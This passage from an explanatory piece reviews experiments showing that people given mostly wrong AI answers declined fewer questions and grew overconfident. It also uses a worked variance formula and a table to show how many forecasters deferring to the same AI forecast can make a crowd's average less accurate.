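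When participants were not rewarded for accuracy, those without the AI declined to answer 17 to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while those with it declined 1 to 6%. The AI group got fewer questions right in total, 9.2% compared with 27.5%, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without.

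Financial incentives helped a little. In three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, these participants did so less often and were somewhat more accurate. But in the experiment that reminded them of the payment before every question, those with the AI still got 16% right, declined to answer 8% and got 76% wrong, for an average loss of 36 cents over six questions. Those without the AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, for an average loss of 3 cents. When the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as search engines' summaries now do, the share of declined questions fell just as much.

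Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants did not know that. Newer models often got most of these questions right, and a person used to such models could reasonably expect a good answer about a film. The experiments show what happens when an AI fails where its users expect it to succeed, and how little they can tell from its answers that it is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues note that they did not test whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

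These were factual questions, and the problem could be milder or more serious with forecasts. A forecaster who knows nothing about an event can express that by giving a probability near its usual frequency. The equivalent mistake in forecasting would be to replace a vague 50% with a chatbot's 85%. Users can't look up next year's inflation as they could a turtle's colour, so if a fluent answer raises confidence in forecasts as much as it did here, they would have to wait for the event to discover that their confidence was misplaced.

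### When many people ask the same source

When people defer to the same forecast, the group can become less accurate even if each member becomes more accurate, because they share the forecast's mistakes.

Take a hundred people who forecast a quantity with independent, unbiased errors that have a spread of 10. The errors mostly cancel when someone averages the forecasts, and the average has an error spread of 10/√100 = 1. Now suppose that everyone sees the same AI forecast, whose error also has a spread of 10, and gives it half the weight. Each person's error falls to √(5² + 5²), or about 7. But the AI's half of the error is the same for everybody, so averaging can't remove it. With n people, a weight w on the AI, and error variances P for each person and A for the AI,

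error variance of the group's average = w² × A + (1 − w)² × P / n

With the numbers above this gives 25 + 0.25, a spread of about 5. Other weights give these results:

| Weight everyone puts on the AI | Error spread of each person | Error spread of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The best weight for each person to put on the AI forecast is 0.5, but the best weight for the accuracy of the group's average is about 0.01. Someone who only wants a good forecast for themselves has no reason to care about this gap. It hurts people who use the combined forecast, such as a company that polls its managers or a trader who relies on a market price.

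Real crowds have less accuracy to lose, because people who read the same news already share errors. If any two people's errors correlate at 0.25, the average of a hundred forecasts has an error spread of 5.1 without AI. Giving the AI half the weight raises this only to 5.6, and giving it a weight of 0.2 lowers it to 4.5. A better AI also does less damage. In the original example, if the AI's error spread were 2 instead of 10, giving it half the weight would raise the average's spread only from 1 to 1.1. Since the best AI systems now match teams of professionals, the loss of accuracy may be small on the questions they handle well. It will be larger where people rely on an ordinary chatbot that is no better than they are.

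Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts share errors. On Metaculus, teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of the ten best. Adding weaker forecasters should help if their errors are independent and they are not much weaker, so this result suggests that many of the bots were wrong in the same direction. However, Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant would make a crowd's combined forecast worse by reducing its diversity, and their data did not consistently support this. Their participants asked their own questions and kept some of their own views, so the assistant did not give everyone the same forecast.

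In Baldinger's data, 54% of the AI's recommendations went to a single fund that tracks the whole American stock market. That concentration is fairly harmless because the fund holds thousands of companies, but it would be riskier in a few individual stocks, and the models that Carlin and colleagues tested did favour companies already in the news. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines whether generative AI leads retail investors to herd, meaning to trade in the same direction at the same time, and also cites early evidence that it makes their trading better informed.

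Forecasts from AI could also become harder to check if many people rely on the same models. A market price is a useful check on a chatbot's forecast as long as traders bring their own information. If many traders take their forecasts from the same few models, and those models use the market price as an input, agreement between the two is no longer evidence that either is right. An organisation can partly protect itself by collecting people's forecasts before they consult the AI, averaging them, and then combining that average with the AI's forecast.
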